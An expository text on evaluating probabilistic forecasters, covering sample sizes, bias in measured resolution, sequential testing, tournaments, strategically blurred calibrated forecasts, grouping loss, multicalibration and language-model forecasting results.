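An advisor can beat a constant forecast, or a rival, by luck. To rule this out, an evaluator needs from a few dozen to several thousand cases with known outcomes, depending on how informative the advisor is.

### Separating an advisor from Flat

Suppose an evaluator scores Flat and Moderate on the same shipments and subtracts Moderate's squared error from Flat's on each one. Flat's squared error is always 0.25. Moderate's is 0.09 in the 70% of cases where its forecast favors the actual outcome, and 0.49 in the rest. The difference is 0.16 in 70% of cases and −0.24 in 30%. Its mean $\mu$ is 0.04, which is Moderate's resolution, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.183.

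Over $n$ independent cases, the average difference has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator reports a difference if the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*), the true mean has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. This gives

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2\approx 7.85\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}.$$

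| Advisor compared with Flat | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.16 | 0.24 | 18 |
| Rare | 0.04 | 0.092 | 41 |
| Moderate | 0.04 | 0.183 | 165 |
| One that gives 45% or 55% | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 3,100 |

If an advisor gives 50% plus $d$ half the time and 50% minus $d$ the other half, $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ is $1/d^2-4$. Halving a small $d$ therefore roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

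Rare needs only a quarter as many cases as Moderate, although the two have the same resolution. It never does worse than Flat, whereas Moderate does worse on 30% of shipments. (The figures for Strong and Rare are rough, because the normal approximation is poor for so few cases. In 41 shipments, Rare would be certain about only six or seven.)

### Comparing two informative advisors

Scoring both advisors on the same questions matters most when their forecasts are similar. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that if two forecasters' probabilities differ by $\delta$ (as a root mean square), the difference between their average Brier scores over $n$ given questions has a standard deviation of at most $\delta/\sqrt n$. For forecasts 5 points apart, this bound is $0.05/\sqrt n$. If each advisor instead had its own set of questions, and its squared errors varied as much as Moderate's,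 the standard deviation would be $0.26/\sqrt n$. The evaluator would then need about 27 times as many questions per advisor for the same precision.

A *bootstrap* gives an interval for the difference without a formula for its standard deviation. The evaluator draws $n$ cases at random from the record, allowing repeats, and averages the paired differences. After the evaluator repeats this thousands of times, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used 10,000 such samples from about 1,500 prediction-market questions, which was enough to detect a difference of 0.009 between two language models.

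Moderate and Rare have exactly the same expected Brier score, so no number of cases can separate them by that score. More cases only narrow the interval around zero, and a test at the 5% level will still give a false positive 5% of the time.

Comparing Moderate and Rare at a particular threshold can reveal a difference between them. At a threshold of 0.5, Moderate earns 0.06 more per shipment than Rare, and detecting this takes about 250 cases if their errors are independent. At 0.8, Rare earns 0.016 more, and about 90 cases are enough, since Moderate never triggers a courier and Rare's couriers are always worth the cost. The logarithmic score also favours Rare, but detecting that difference takes about 2,060 cases. The evaluator has to fix the threshold in advance, or the measured difference will tend to be too high, as estimates of the informativeness gap do.

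### Why measured resolution is usually too high

Instead of comparing Brier scores, an evaluator might sort the forecasts into bins and compute resolution directly. This makes even pure noise look informative. Suppose the forecasts have nothing to do with the outcomes. In a bin with $n_k$ cases, the observed frequency still varies around the base rate $\bar y$ by chance, with a variance of $\bar y(1-\bar y)/n_k$. Weighting each of the $K$ bins by its share of cases, $n_k/n$, gives a total of $K\bar y(1-\bar y)/n$. Resolution measures departures from the observed base rate, which also varies by chance, and allowing for this removes one bin's worth. The expected resolution of pure noise is then

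$$\frac{(K-1)\,\bar y(1-\bar y)}{n}.$$

With ten bins, 200 cases and a base rate of 50%, this is about 0.011, which is more than a quarter of Moderate's resolution and over four times the resolution of the advisor that gives 45% or 55%. If an advisor never repeats a forecast and each forecast gets its own bin, the formula gives almost 0.25, which is why that trick works.

For an informative advisor the expected error is

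$$\frac1n\Big[\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)-\bar y(1-\bar y)\Big],$$

where $q_k$ is the true frequency in bin $k$, provided no bin is empty. For Moderate, with one bin per forecast, this is $+0.17/n$. For Strong it is $-0.07/n$, so its resolution comes out very slightly too low. Ferro and Fricker (2012) note that the bias can go in either direction. Measured calibration error is always too high on average, and the errors in the three terms cancel when they are added up, so the Brier score itself is unbiased. This is a good reason to rely on paired Brier differences.

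Ferro and Fricker also prove that no unbiased version of the split exists, but they propose a correction that removes most of the bias. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on 100 simulated records of 250 cases each, with six forecast values and a true resolution of 0.029. The usual estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average, close to the 0.0035 that the formula predicts. The corrected estimate was too low by 0.0003 on average. But the estimates still had a standard deviation of about 0.0085, so for a single record of this size, chance caused more error than bias did.

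The logarithmic score has a similar bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) gives this bias as $(K-1)/(2n)$ and warns that resolution is less reliable for methods with many distinct outputs.

### Recalibrating without bins

The choice of bins can also change the result. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, one method's calibration diagram for 86 days of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, looks drastically different with 9, 10 or 11 bins. The paper's alternative, CORP, sets the bins from the data using *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the event never becomes less frequent as the forecast probability rises.

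Suppose five shipments have forecasts of 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the second, fourth and fifth arrive late. Their individual frequencies of lateness are 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% and 100%. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 50%. The rest are already in order. With more data, the method keeps merging neighbours until no frequency is higher than the next. Resolution is then, as before, how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the base rate, and it is never negative.

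In Niamey, the European weather centre's forecasts had a worse Brier score than a forecast based on past climate (0.266 against 0.234) but a higher resolution (0.044 against 0.032). Recalibration might therefore have made them the better choice, although with 86 days of data, the 0.012 difference in resolution could easily be due to chance.

CORP reduces the bias from noise but doesn't remove it. The five shipments above have a measured resolution of 0.14, nearly as high as Strong's, but five cases are too few to trust that figure. For forecasts that are all different and unrelated to the outcomes, the sum $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$ replaces $K-1$ in the noise formula. With 200 cases and a base rate of 50%, such forecasts have an expected resolution of about 0.006, roughly half the figure for ten bins.

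Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate with a straight line instead, which reduces $K-1$ to 1. A line can't correct every kind of miscalibration, but it is stable enough that they could develop the first formal tests of whether two forecasters have equal resolution. Such tests can detect differences that the overall score obscures. For example, in surveys of expected US inflation, professional forecasters usually do not score significantly better than consumers, but their resolution is significantly higher under the new test.

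Dimitriadis and Puke also show how a long record can mislead someone who tests only calibration. With enough data, a test can detect a calibration error too small to matter. They compared two models of the daily variance of a stock-index future over 14 years. A standard test rejected the calibration of the better-scoring model, whose calibration error was 0.034 and whose resolution was 6.73 on the score they used. It did not reject the other model, whose resolution was 5.95.

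### Checking results as they arrive

The sample sizes above apply to an evaluator who chooses the number of cases in advance and tests once. Someone who tests after every shipment and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if the two advisors are equally good.

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give tests that remain valid however often the evaluator looks. The idea is to bet against the claim under test. To test the claim that Moderate is no better than Flat, start with \$1 and, after $n$ cases with paired differences $D_1,\dots,D_n$, let the stake be

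$$W_n=\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n D_i-0.02\,n\Big).$$

The 0.02 is large enough that the stake cannot grow on average if the claim is true. The chance that the stake ever reaches \$40 is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. A second bet in the other direction brings the total risk of a false result to at most 5%.

If Moderate really is better, the exponent grows by an average of $0.04-0.02=0.02$ per case, so it typically takes about 184 cases to reach \$40. In a single planned test, the expected difference becomes significant at 81 cases, so being free to look at any time more than doubles the number of cases needed. This bet is also tuned to Moderate. An evaluator doesn't know the size of the difference in advance, so Choe and Ramdas average over many bets. They also use the observed variance to make the test more sensitive.

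They applied the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Probabilities derived from betting odds had a better Brier score than a constant 50%, by 0.007 to 0.011. The betting-odds probabilities also beat FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, by 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the stake on that comparison reached 2,979. The method assumes nothing about how the games' outcomes arise, but its conclusion concerns only the average over the games played, so the forecaster with the worse average score may still be better for some kinds of game.

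### Skill that comes from the mix of questions

Even a very large test can mislead if it mixes easy distinctions with hard ones. Suppose half the questions come from a family with a base rate of 10% and half from one with a base rate of 90%. An advisor that gives every question its family's base rate has a resolution of 0.16, the same as Strong, but within either family it is as uninformative as Flat. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that evaluators give weather forecasts undeserved credit in this way when they pool places and seasons with different climates.

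The evaluator can fix this by using each family's own base rate as the baseline. Consider a perfectly calibrated advisor that gives forecasts of 5% and 15% in the first family and 85% and 95% in the second, all four equally often. Against the overall base rate of 50%, its advantage is 0.1625, which takes about 16 cases to detect. Against the family base rates of 10% and 90%, its advantage is 0.0025, which takes about 1,100 cases. The second comparison is the relevant one for any user who can already tell the families apart. The evaluator should define the families before seeing the results and, where possible, estimate their base rates from earlier cases.

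The wording of questions can have the same effect. If 10% of shipments are late, and half the questions ask whether a shipment will be late and half whether it will be on time, an advisor can get a resolution of 0.16 just by reading the question. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that the standard splits cannot account for how questions label their outcomes.

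In the prediction-market study by Li and colleagues, each model's Brier score varied by 0.07 to 0.13 between subjects such as weather and sports, far more than scores differed between similar models. The study compared models with a single base rate across all subjects, so part of a model's advantage may come from recognising which subject a question is about.

### Correlated questions and rare events

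The calculations so far treat each case as independent, but ten shipments on the same delayed vessel provide less evidence than ten independent cases. If each vessel carries $m$ shipments, and the paired differences for two shipments on the same vessel have correlation $\rho$, the evaluator needs $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many cases. With ten shipments per vessel and a correlation of 0.2, the 165 cases needed for Moderate become about 460. A bootstrap should then draw whole vessels instead of single shipments. CORP's error bands also assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases.

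Rare events require much larger samples. Suppose that 1% of shipments are lost, and that an advisor forecasts a 5% chance of loss for a tenth of shipments and about 0.56% for the rest. Half of all losses are in the group with the higher forecast, which could be very useful to someone deciding what to insure. But the advisor's Brier score is only 0.00018 better than that of a constant 1% forecast, and detecting this difference takes about 7,700 cases, including 77 losses. With the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to low thresholds, it takes about 4,300 cases.

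If records of past losses exist, the evaluator can save most of this work by sampling lost and safe shipments separately. This advisor gives its higher forecast to 50% of the lost shipments and 9.6% of the safe ones, so fewer than 20 of each are enough to show a difference. This works only if the advisor hasn't seen the outcomes. The evaluator also can't check the advisor's calibration on such a sample without correcting for the true base rate.

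### Luck and skill in tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions and the best total score wins. If every question is a fair coin toss, Flat is the ideal forecaster. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random has a slightly worse expected Brier score, 0.26 against Flat's 0.25. But MacKay calculates that this person has a 16% chance of beating Flat over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

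With hundreds of contestants, some of the less accurate ones will score well by luck. Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*. In 78% of two-person contests, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 percentage points beat one with a typical error of 15 points. But with 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants varied more, and a few happened to err in the direction of what actually occurred.

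The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently, which is unrealistic because they usually rely on much of the same evidence. The simulations therefore show that a winner can easily be mediocre, but not how often this happens in real tournaments.

MacKay describes a forecasting tournament that his mathematics department ran on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He beat the runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, by 0.002. But by MacKay's own rule of thumb, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster.

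An evaluator who tests many advisors against Flat has the same problem. With 20 candidates, dividing the 5% significance level by 20 keeps the overall risk of a false result at 5%, but raises the number of cases needed for Moderate from 165 to about 310.

Testing the leaders again on new questions gives better evidence of skill, because earlier luck doesn't help them there. Aldous quotes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, who each year put the top performers from a series of geopolitical tournaments into elite teams of "superforecasters". The superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions. Their scores should have fallen back towards the average if the selection had mostly rewarded luck. Working in elite teams may also have helped them, so the result doesn't show how much of their accuracy was individual skill.

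## Advisors that withhold or fail to use information

Suppose a vendor's advisor has exactly Moderate's record, with calibrated forecasts of 30% and 70% and a Brier score of 0.21. The vendor may have forecasts as good as Strong's and blur them before passing them on. Or it may have collected all the data behind Strong's forecasts but trained a model that uses the data poorly. The user sees the same forecasts and outcomes either way, but fixing the first problem requires giving the vendor a reason to be candid, while fixing the second requires a better model.

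### What a calibrated expert can hold back

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an expert who knows the true probability of each event and has a stake in what the user does, such as an analyst who earns commission on an asset. The user doesn't know how the events arise and checks only whether past forecasts were calibrated, within a margin of error that shrinks towards zero. While the expert passes this test, the user treats each forecast as the true probability. Whenever the expert fails, the user ignores the forecast and the expert incurs a penalty.

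In their example, tomorrow's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as today's. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The table compares three sets of forecasts over the same ten days.

| Forecasts | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 80% or 20% | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | Yes |
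| Blurred, 60% or 40% | 3 days of 5 | 2 days of 5 | Yes |
| Extreme, 100% or 0% | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | No |

The expert can keep up the blurred forecasts in the long run by garbling the honest ones, just as garbling turned Strong into Moderate. The expert swaps each honest forecast for the other one with probability 1/3 and relabels the result as 60% or 40%. The forecasts stay calibrated, but their resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.01.

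Jain and Perchet prove that if a process's statistical behaviour doesn't drift and its long-run frequencies converge, the forecasts that a calibrated expert can issue in the long run are exactly the *mean-preserving contractions* of the honest ones. A contraction merges honest forecasts into their averages, which is the reverse of a mean-preserving spread.

The first half of the proof shows that every calibrated forecast must be an average of honest ones. On the days with a given forecast, the event's frequency is close to the average of its true probabilities, and calibration requires that average to equal the forecast. The second half shows that the expert can produce any such averages by randomising in the right proportions, as in the rain example.

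The honest forecasts are therefore at least as informative, in the Blackwell order, as any others that pass the test. An expert can be as vague as it likes and still pass, but it can't exaggerate what it knows. For example, an expert with Strong's information could give Strong's, Moderate's or Flat's forecasts and pass, but not Rare's, because no average of 10% and 90% reaches 100%.

### How much an expert can gain by blurring

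The most the expert can earn is the average payoff from the best contraction, if the penalty is high enough to make deliberate failures unprofitable. This equals the sender's best payoff in *Bayesian persuasion*, a standard model in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. In Jain and Perchet's model, the calibration test replaces this commitment.

This can cost a user money. Suppose that the courier company supplies the shipping firm's forecasts, has the same information as Strong, and makes \$10 on every courier. The firm sends a courier whenever the forecast is at least 60%. With honest forecasts, it would send one for 50 of every 100 shipments.

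The company can do better by taking the 50 shipments with a 90% chance of lateness, adding 30 of those with a 10% chance, and forecasting 60% for all of them. Of these 80 shipments, 45 + 3 = 48 are late, which is 60%. The company forecasts 10% for the other 20 shipments, which is their true chance. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the firm now sends 80 couriers instead of 50.

No calibrated forecasts could lead to more sales. If a share $m$ of shipments gets a forecast of at least 60%, and the rest get at least 10%, the forecasts can average 50% overall only if $0.6m+0.1(1-m)\le0.5$, so $m$ is at most 0.8.

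The firm only breaks even when it sends a courier at a forecast of exactly 60%, so the blurred forecasts are worth nothing to it. Strong's honest forecasts would have been worth 0.15 per shipment, or \$150 if a late shipment costs \$1,000. The blurred forecasts have a resolution of 0.04, the same as Moderate's and Rare's, so the company's advisor looks like an honest one with modest knowledge.

Tolerating a small calibration error makes things worse. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) derives the best strategy for an expert who may have an expected calibration error (ECE) up to a fixed limit, and whose payoff depends only on the forecast. The expert overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and stays calibrated in the middle. If the firm allowed an ECE of 0.05, the courier company could forecast 60% for 90 of every 100 shipments, of which only 49 would be late. The firm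 would then lose 0.05 per shipment, so it would be better off with no advice.

A weaker check requires only that forecasts be right on average among the cases that lead to the same action. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies self-interested predictors under this condition. For the shipping firm, the limit is still 80 couriers, because the calculation above uses only averages.

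Paying the courier company based on its Brier score could make honest forecasting worthwhile. Blurring raises the company's Brier score from 0.09 to 0.21 and earns it an extra \$3 per shipment. Suppose the firm keeps the calibration test and also pays the company a fee that falls by \$25 for each unit of squared error. Blurring then costs the company $0.12\times\$25=\$3$, which cancels the gain. With any steeper penalty, honest forecasts are the company's best choice among calibrated forecasts. But the firm has to know roughly what the company earns from each courier. Jain and Perchet leave open the general question of which tests make honest forecasting optimal.

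### Experts who know nothing, and a platform that blurs

Foster and Vohra proved that an expert can be calibrated without any knowledge. Jain and Perchet ask how much such an expert can earn. If each outcome depends only on a fixed number of recent ones, and the expert doesn't know how, the expert can guarantee roughly what they would earn by always forecasting the base rate. If an adversary picks the outcomes, the guarantee can be lower, because the adversary can vary how often the event occurs from one stretch to the next without changing the overall base rate.

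An ignorant courier company can still be believed, but it might sell nothing because the base rate of 50% is below the firm's threshold. An informed one can earn much more, selling 50 couriers per 100 shipments if it is honest and 80 if it blurs its advice.

Jain and Perchet's main application is a hypothetical financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a high or low state. The state persists from one day to the next with 95% probability, so honest forecasts are 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the platform longer because users do more of their own research before they feel sure enough to act.

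For suitable weights on these two goals, the platform does best by forecasting 15% or 85%, which it achieves by swapping its honest forecasts one time in nine. Its resolution falls from about 0.20 to 0.12. The more it values reputation, the more precise its forecasts become, up to the honest ones. It would like to forecast 0% and 100%, but the calibration test rules that out. (An advisor may also coarsen its forecasts to make them easier to use, which is a different motive.)

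### Users who learn from results instead

A user who ignores calibration and judges an advisor by results may not see that better forecasts were available. Someone has *no regret* about a forecast if, over all the occasions when they received it, no single action would have earned them more in the long run. Jain and Perchet prove that a user who trusts calibrated forecasts will have no regret, which is a reason to trust them. But this standard only compares actions given the forecasts the user received. The shipping firm has no regret about its 80 couriers, because sending none would also have earned it zero, even though better forecasts were available.

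Some learning rules do even worse than the calibration test. Suppose that, for each forecast, the user tallies what every action would have earned and takes the action with the highest total. Jain and Perchet show that, apart from some exceptional cases with tied actions, an informed expert can earn at least as much from this user as under the calibration test, and sometimes more.

In their example, the event has a true probability of 20% or 80%, and the expert labels each occasion "low" or "high". The expert labels honestly for the first half of the game and reverses the labels for the second. Because the user's tallies adjust slowly, the user keeps the old action for each label through the first eleventh of the second half, then switches to one that is also wrong for the true probability. For the rest of the game the user earns 3.8 per period, but could have earned 6.4 with honest labels.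 The expert earns about 2.55 per period over the whole game, compared with at most 2 under the calibration test. The expert would have failed that test, because by the end the event has followed each label half the time.

### Data that an advisor did not use

An advisor can also be vague because its model missed something in the data. Let $r(x)$ be the probability of the event given all the data $x$ on a case, and let $q(p)$ be the event's frequency among cases with forecast $p$. The *grouping loss* is

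$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x)-q(p))^2\big],$$

the average variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, credits the term to Kull and Flach and suggests that "information gap loss" would also be a suitable name. It fits because the grouping loss equals the resolution that the data would allow, minus the resolution that the advisor achieves.

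*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that puts a group of people at a 60% risk of cancer. If half of them have a true risk of 100% and half have a true risk of 20%, each true risk differs from the forecast by 0.4, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. High accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss, because a model can put every case on the correct side of 50% and still give the same 70% forecast to cases with true probabilities of 55% and 85%.

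Writing $p$, $q$ and $r$ for the three quantities, the Brier score splits into

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-q)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(r-q)^2]+\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)],$$

which are the calibration error, the grouping loss, and the uncertainty that remains even with perfect use of the data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove a similar split for every proper score. They illustrate it with an advisor that always gives 50% when the data would support forecasts of 10% and 90%. This is Flat with Strong's data, and its grouping loss is 0.16, all of Strong's resolution. Recalibration can remove only the first of the three terms.

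Unused data may or may not affect a decision. In the cancer example, a doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 15% would treat both halves of the group anyway. A doctor with a threshold of 50% would treat everyone in the group, although half of them should go untreated. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give bounds on the cost. Take a user with threshold $t$ who acts on a group where the event's frequency is $q\ge t$, and let $g$ be the grouping loss in that group. In the units of the courier decision, the user loses at least

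$$g-(1-q)(q-t)$$

per case compared with someone who knew the true probabilities, whenever this is positive. For the doctor with a 50% threshold the bound is $0.16-0.4\times0.1=0.12$, and the actual loss is 0.15. In experiments on language tasks, such bounds identified the cases where fine-tuning a model improved decisions more than recalibration alone did.

### Checking subgroups

The true probabilities $r(x)$ are never visible, so nobody can compute the grouping loss directly. But an evaluator can split the cases that share a forecast into subgroups and compare how often the event happens in each. If subgroup $j$ contains a share $s_j$ of the cases with forecast $p$, and the event happens in a share $q_j$ of that subgroup, the part of the grouping loss that the split reveals is

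$$\sum_j s_j\,(q_j-q)^2.$$

The variation inside each subgroup stays hidden, so the result is a lower bound.

Suppose Flat's vendor holds both carrier and weather records, which together would support Strong's forecasts. An evaluator who knows only the carriers finds that one is late 30% of the time and the other 70%. This evaluator can see a grouping loss of $0.2^2=0.04$, but not the remaining 0.12, which comes from the weather.

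Small subgroups differ by chance, so the raw formula tends to give too high a figure. The method in *Beyond calibration* corrects for this by using part of the data to choose the subgroups with a decision tree and the rest to measure them. It also subtracts the variation from putting slightly different forecasts into the same bin.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied this method to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. Most had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 unusual renditions of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and origami, and recalibration left this loss unchanged. One recalibrated model, ConvNeXt Tiny, was strongly overconfident about some kinds of image and underconfident about others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics it had not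 been trained on but showed no sign of it on familiar ones. An evaluator who tests an advisor only on familiar cases could therefore miss its grouping loss.

Overall figures can also hide serious errors in small groups. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Mistral-7B for people's birth dates and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were. Its calibration curve was close to ideal overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Even so, the estimated grouping loss was less than 2% of the Brier score. They also used a decision tree to find subgroups from the model's internal representation of each question, because hand-chosen categories may miss the real source of the variation.

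### Multicalibration

A forecaster is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated within each one. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent a form of discrimination. A lender could predict that everyone in a disadvantaged community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The forecasts would be calibrated, but the lender would refuse people who were very likely to repay.

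An auditor who looks for such groups after the outcomes are known will always find some that did better than forecast. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that the learning algorithm may have missed information in the data, or the people in the group may have been lucky. They hold a forecaster responsible only for groups that a specified kind of computation, such as a small decision tree, could have picked out from the data in advance.

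In *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) turn the definition into a practical test. They replace groups with a broad class of models and prove that a forecaster is multicalibrated for the class exactly when no model in it has a lower squared error than the forecaster on cases that share a forecast. An evaluator can therefore take the shipments that an advisor put at 70%, fit a model to the other data about them, and check whether it has a lower squared error than a constant 70% on new shipments with that forecast. If it does, the data contained information that the forecasts left out. Repeating this at every forecast level and replacing the old forecasts with the model's also produces a better advisor. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues suggest such methods as an alternative to fine-tuning that takes fewer resources.

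An uninformative advisor can pass the test if the evaluator picks uninformative variables. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that a constant forecast is approximately multicalibrated even for a very large number of randomly chosen groups, because the event happens at about the base rate in each. They prove that passing guarantees the best possible forecasts only if the class of models is rich enough that, wherever the true probability varies, some model in the class can do better than a constant forecast.

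### Why the record cannot show the cause

Even unlimited forecasts and outcomes don't show why an advisor's resolution is low. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the remaining uncertainty further, into a part due to unrecorded facts and a part due to chance. The table applies this split to four advisors with Moderate's record. In the last three rows, carrier and weather together determine whether a shipment's chance of lateness is 10% or 90%.

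| Why the forecasts are only 30% or 70% | Grouping loss | Loss from unrecorded facts | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness depends only on the carrier and chance | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Nobody recorded the weather | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The advisor had weather data but didn't use them | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The advisor used weather data but blurred the result | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 |

Each row adds up to a Brier score of 0.21, and all four have the same joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, so no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can distinguish them. An evaluator who obtains the weather data can rule out the first row, and also the second if the advisor had the same data. The last two rows still can't be told apart, because subgroup checks show that information is missing from the forecasts but not whether the advisor ever extracted it.

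### What a stronger forecaster adds

An evaluator without the weather data could use another advisor's forecasts instead. If Strong has forecast the same shipments, the evaluator can use its forecasts to split the ones that Moderate put at 70%. Suppose Strong gave 90% to three quarters of them and 10% to the rest, and both forecasts matched the actual frequencies. Moderate's grouping loss on these shipments is then at least 0.12 relative to the information behind Strong's forecasts.

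The comparison needs outcomes as well as forecasts. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an evaluator can sometimes improve a forecaster without outcomes, by comparing it with a calibrated reference. But the improvement is guaranteed only if the two sets of forecasts contradict each other, as when one averages 40% and the other 50%. Two calibrated advisors never contradict each other in this way. Without outcomes, an advisor that chose between 10% and 90% by coin toss could be indistinguishable from Strong.

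When a powerful reference model is available, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest treating its forecasts as the true probabilities. The grouping loss is the mean squared difference between the reference's forecasts and the advisor's recalibrated forecasts. This can overstate the loss if the advisor has information that the reference lacks. If Strong and Moderate make independent errors, the method gives Moderate a grouping loss of 0.149, but the correct figure relative to their combined information is 0.126.

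The evaluator can avoid this by checking how often the event happens for each combination of forecasts, as in Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test.

A strict version of the test needs a lot of data. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated it with two forecasters and five forecast levels, which gave 25 combinations to check, some of which hardly ever occurred. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 cases and 85% with a million. An evaluator with a shorter record would do better to merge the rare combinations, or to test whether adding the reference's forecasts improves the Brier score on new cases.

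If the reference used only data that the advisor also had, the advisor either failed to use them or withheld the result. Changing the advisor's incentives may help show which. If the evaluator starts paying by the Brier score and the advisor's resolution rises at once, with no new data or model, the advisor was probably withholding information. If nothing changes, the advisor may have nothing more to reveal, or the payment may be too small to outweigh what it gains by blurring its forecasts.

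## How language models compare on calibration and resolution

Language models with nearly the same calibration error can differ a good deal in resolution. The clearest evidence comes from forecasts of real events, where no model can look up the answer.

### Forecasts of real events

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) compared five models on roughly 1,500 questions about late 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a particular eye drug by the end of the year. They separated research from forecasting. In October 2025 an agent searched the web for evidence on each question, and a model then read that evidence and gave a probability.

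| Forecasts by | Research by | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | 0.134 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 | 0.155 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The best and worst Brier scores differ by 0.045, of which resolution accounts for 0.031 and calibration for 0.013. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Mini are almost equally well calibrated, but Gemini 3 Pro's resolution is 27% higher. Both read the same research, so the difference must come from how they used it or from what they had already learned in training. GPT-5 Mini is slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, so anyone choosing between those two by calibration would pick GPT-5 Mini, even though it is less informative.

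Much of the calibration error comes from a bias towards "yes". The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. This bias adds at least 0.006 to every model's calibration error, and about 0.016 to that of the model with the highest average forecast.

Errors in the recorded outcomes could explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's lead, because agents running on the same model decided most of those outcomes. If the model makes the same mistakes as a judge and as a forecaster, its score will look too good. A human check of 100 questions found two with the wrong yes-or-no outcome.

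Bosse and colleagues also tested whether more research helps. For 500 of the questions, they had GPT-5 research and forecast several smaller questions first, then gave the results to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The whole gain came from calibration error, which fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while measured resolution worsened from 0.091 to 0.083. With 500 questions these changes could partly be chance, but they show that a better score after more research doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts distinguish cases better.

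In their prediction-market study, Li and colleagues gave models only the question, with no research. The four Claude models they tested scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on recent questions, compared with 0.216 for a constant forecast of the base rate. They report calibration and resolution separately only for Opus, so we can't tell whether the four models differ in resolution, but the Opus results do show how the two change when a model can no longer rely on memory.

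| Opus | Settled by the end of 2024 | Settled from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus's training data could have included the outcomes of the older questions, but mostly not those of the newer ones. As we would expect, its resolution was lower on the newer questions, by 0.014. Its Brier score still improved, because its calibration improved by 0.011 and the newer questions had a base rate further from 50%, which lowered every forecaster's score by 0.018. Without the change in base rate, Opus would have scored slightly worse on the newer questions.

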